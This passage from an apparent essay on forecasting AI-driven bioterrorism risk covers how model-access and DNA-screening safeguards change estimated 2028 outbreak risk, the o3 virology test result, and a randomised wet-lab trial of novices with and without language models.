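| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies keep their most advanced models closed and protect them against attempts to bypass their restrictions, and the law requires companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. Together, these two measures remove 0.85 of the 0.95 points of risk that the AI capability adds. Someone who wanted to fund only one of them would need a separate estimate for it.

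These figures show what the safeguards would achieve, but a funder also needs to know how likely they are and how much a grant could change that. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI has a 50% chance of reaching this level in time, that the safeguards do nothing if it doesn't, and that a campaign makes companies and governments ten percentage points more likely to adopt both. The campaign would cut the risk for 2028 by 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.85, or about 0.04 points. Each such epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people, so this would prevent at least 42 expected deaths that year. Quoting the whole 0.85 points would exaggerate the campaign's benefit twentyfold.

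Most participants had expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so in April 2025. Anyone who applied the table's conditional estimates mechanically would have raised the risk for 2028 from 0.3% to 1.5%. Yet when the institute later surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, the median was still 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

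The two groups contained different people, some of whom may not have known about the o3 result. A high test score may also have meant more to the first group as an assumption than it did as a fact. People who suppose that AI has passed a hard test are likely to imagine that it has also become more useful in a real laboratory, but AI can pass the test without becoming more useful there.

A randomised trial gives some support to this explanation. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the trial, in which the nonprofit Active Site had 153 novices spend eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of the novices with only the internet, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had language models from the summer of 2025. The difference was not statistically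 significant. The median forecaster had expected 12% and 27%, respectively.

Once they knew the result, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the probability of a large outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had also given estimates in advance for other possible results. Their median estimate was 0.7% if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI, compared with 5% without it.

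This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor. Nobody can score a forecast of a rare catastrophe in time to use it, but Parry and colleagues could score forecasts of the trial, and superforecasters did better than virologists. The result is only indirect evidence about either group's estimates of an outbreak, since someone who predicts laboratory results well may still be bad at predicting what terrorists will do. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* therefore splits an attack into stages with a six-parameter model. It draws on past cases of bioterrorism, interviews, a forecasting survey and, where bioterrorism has no precedent, comparable events from other fields. The model still contains guesses, but readers can see which stage each guess affects and which stages a safeguard would change.
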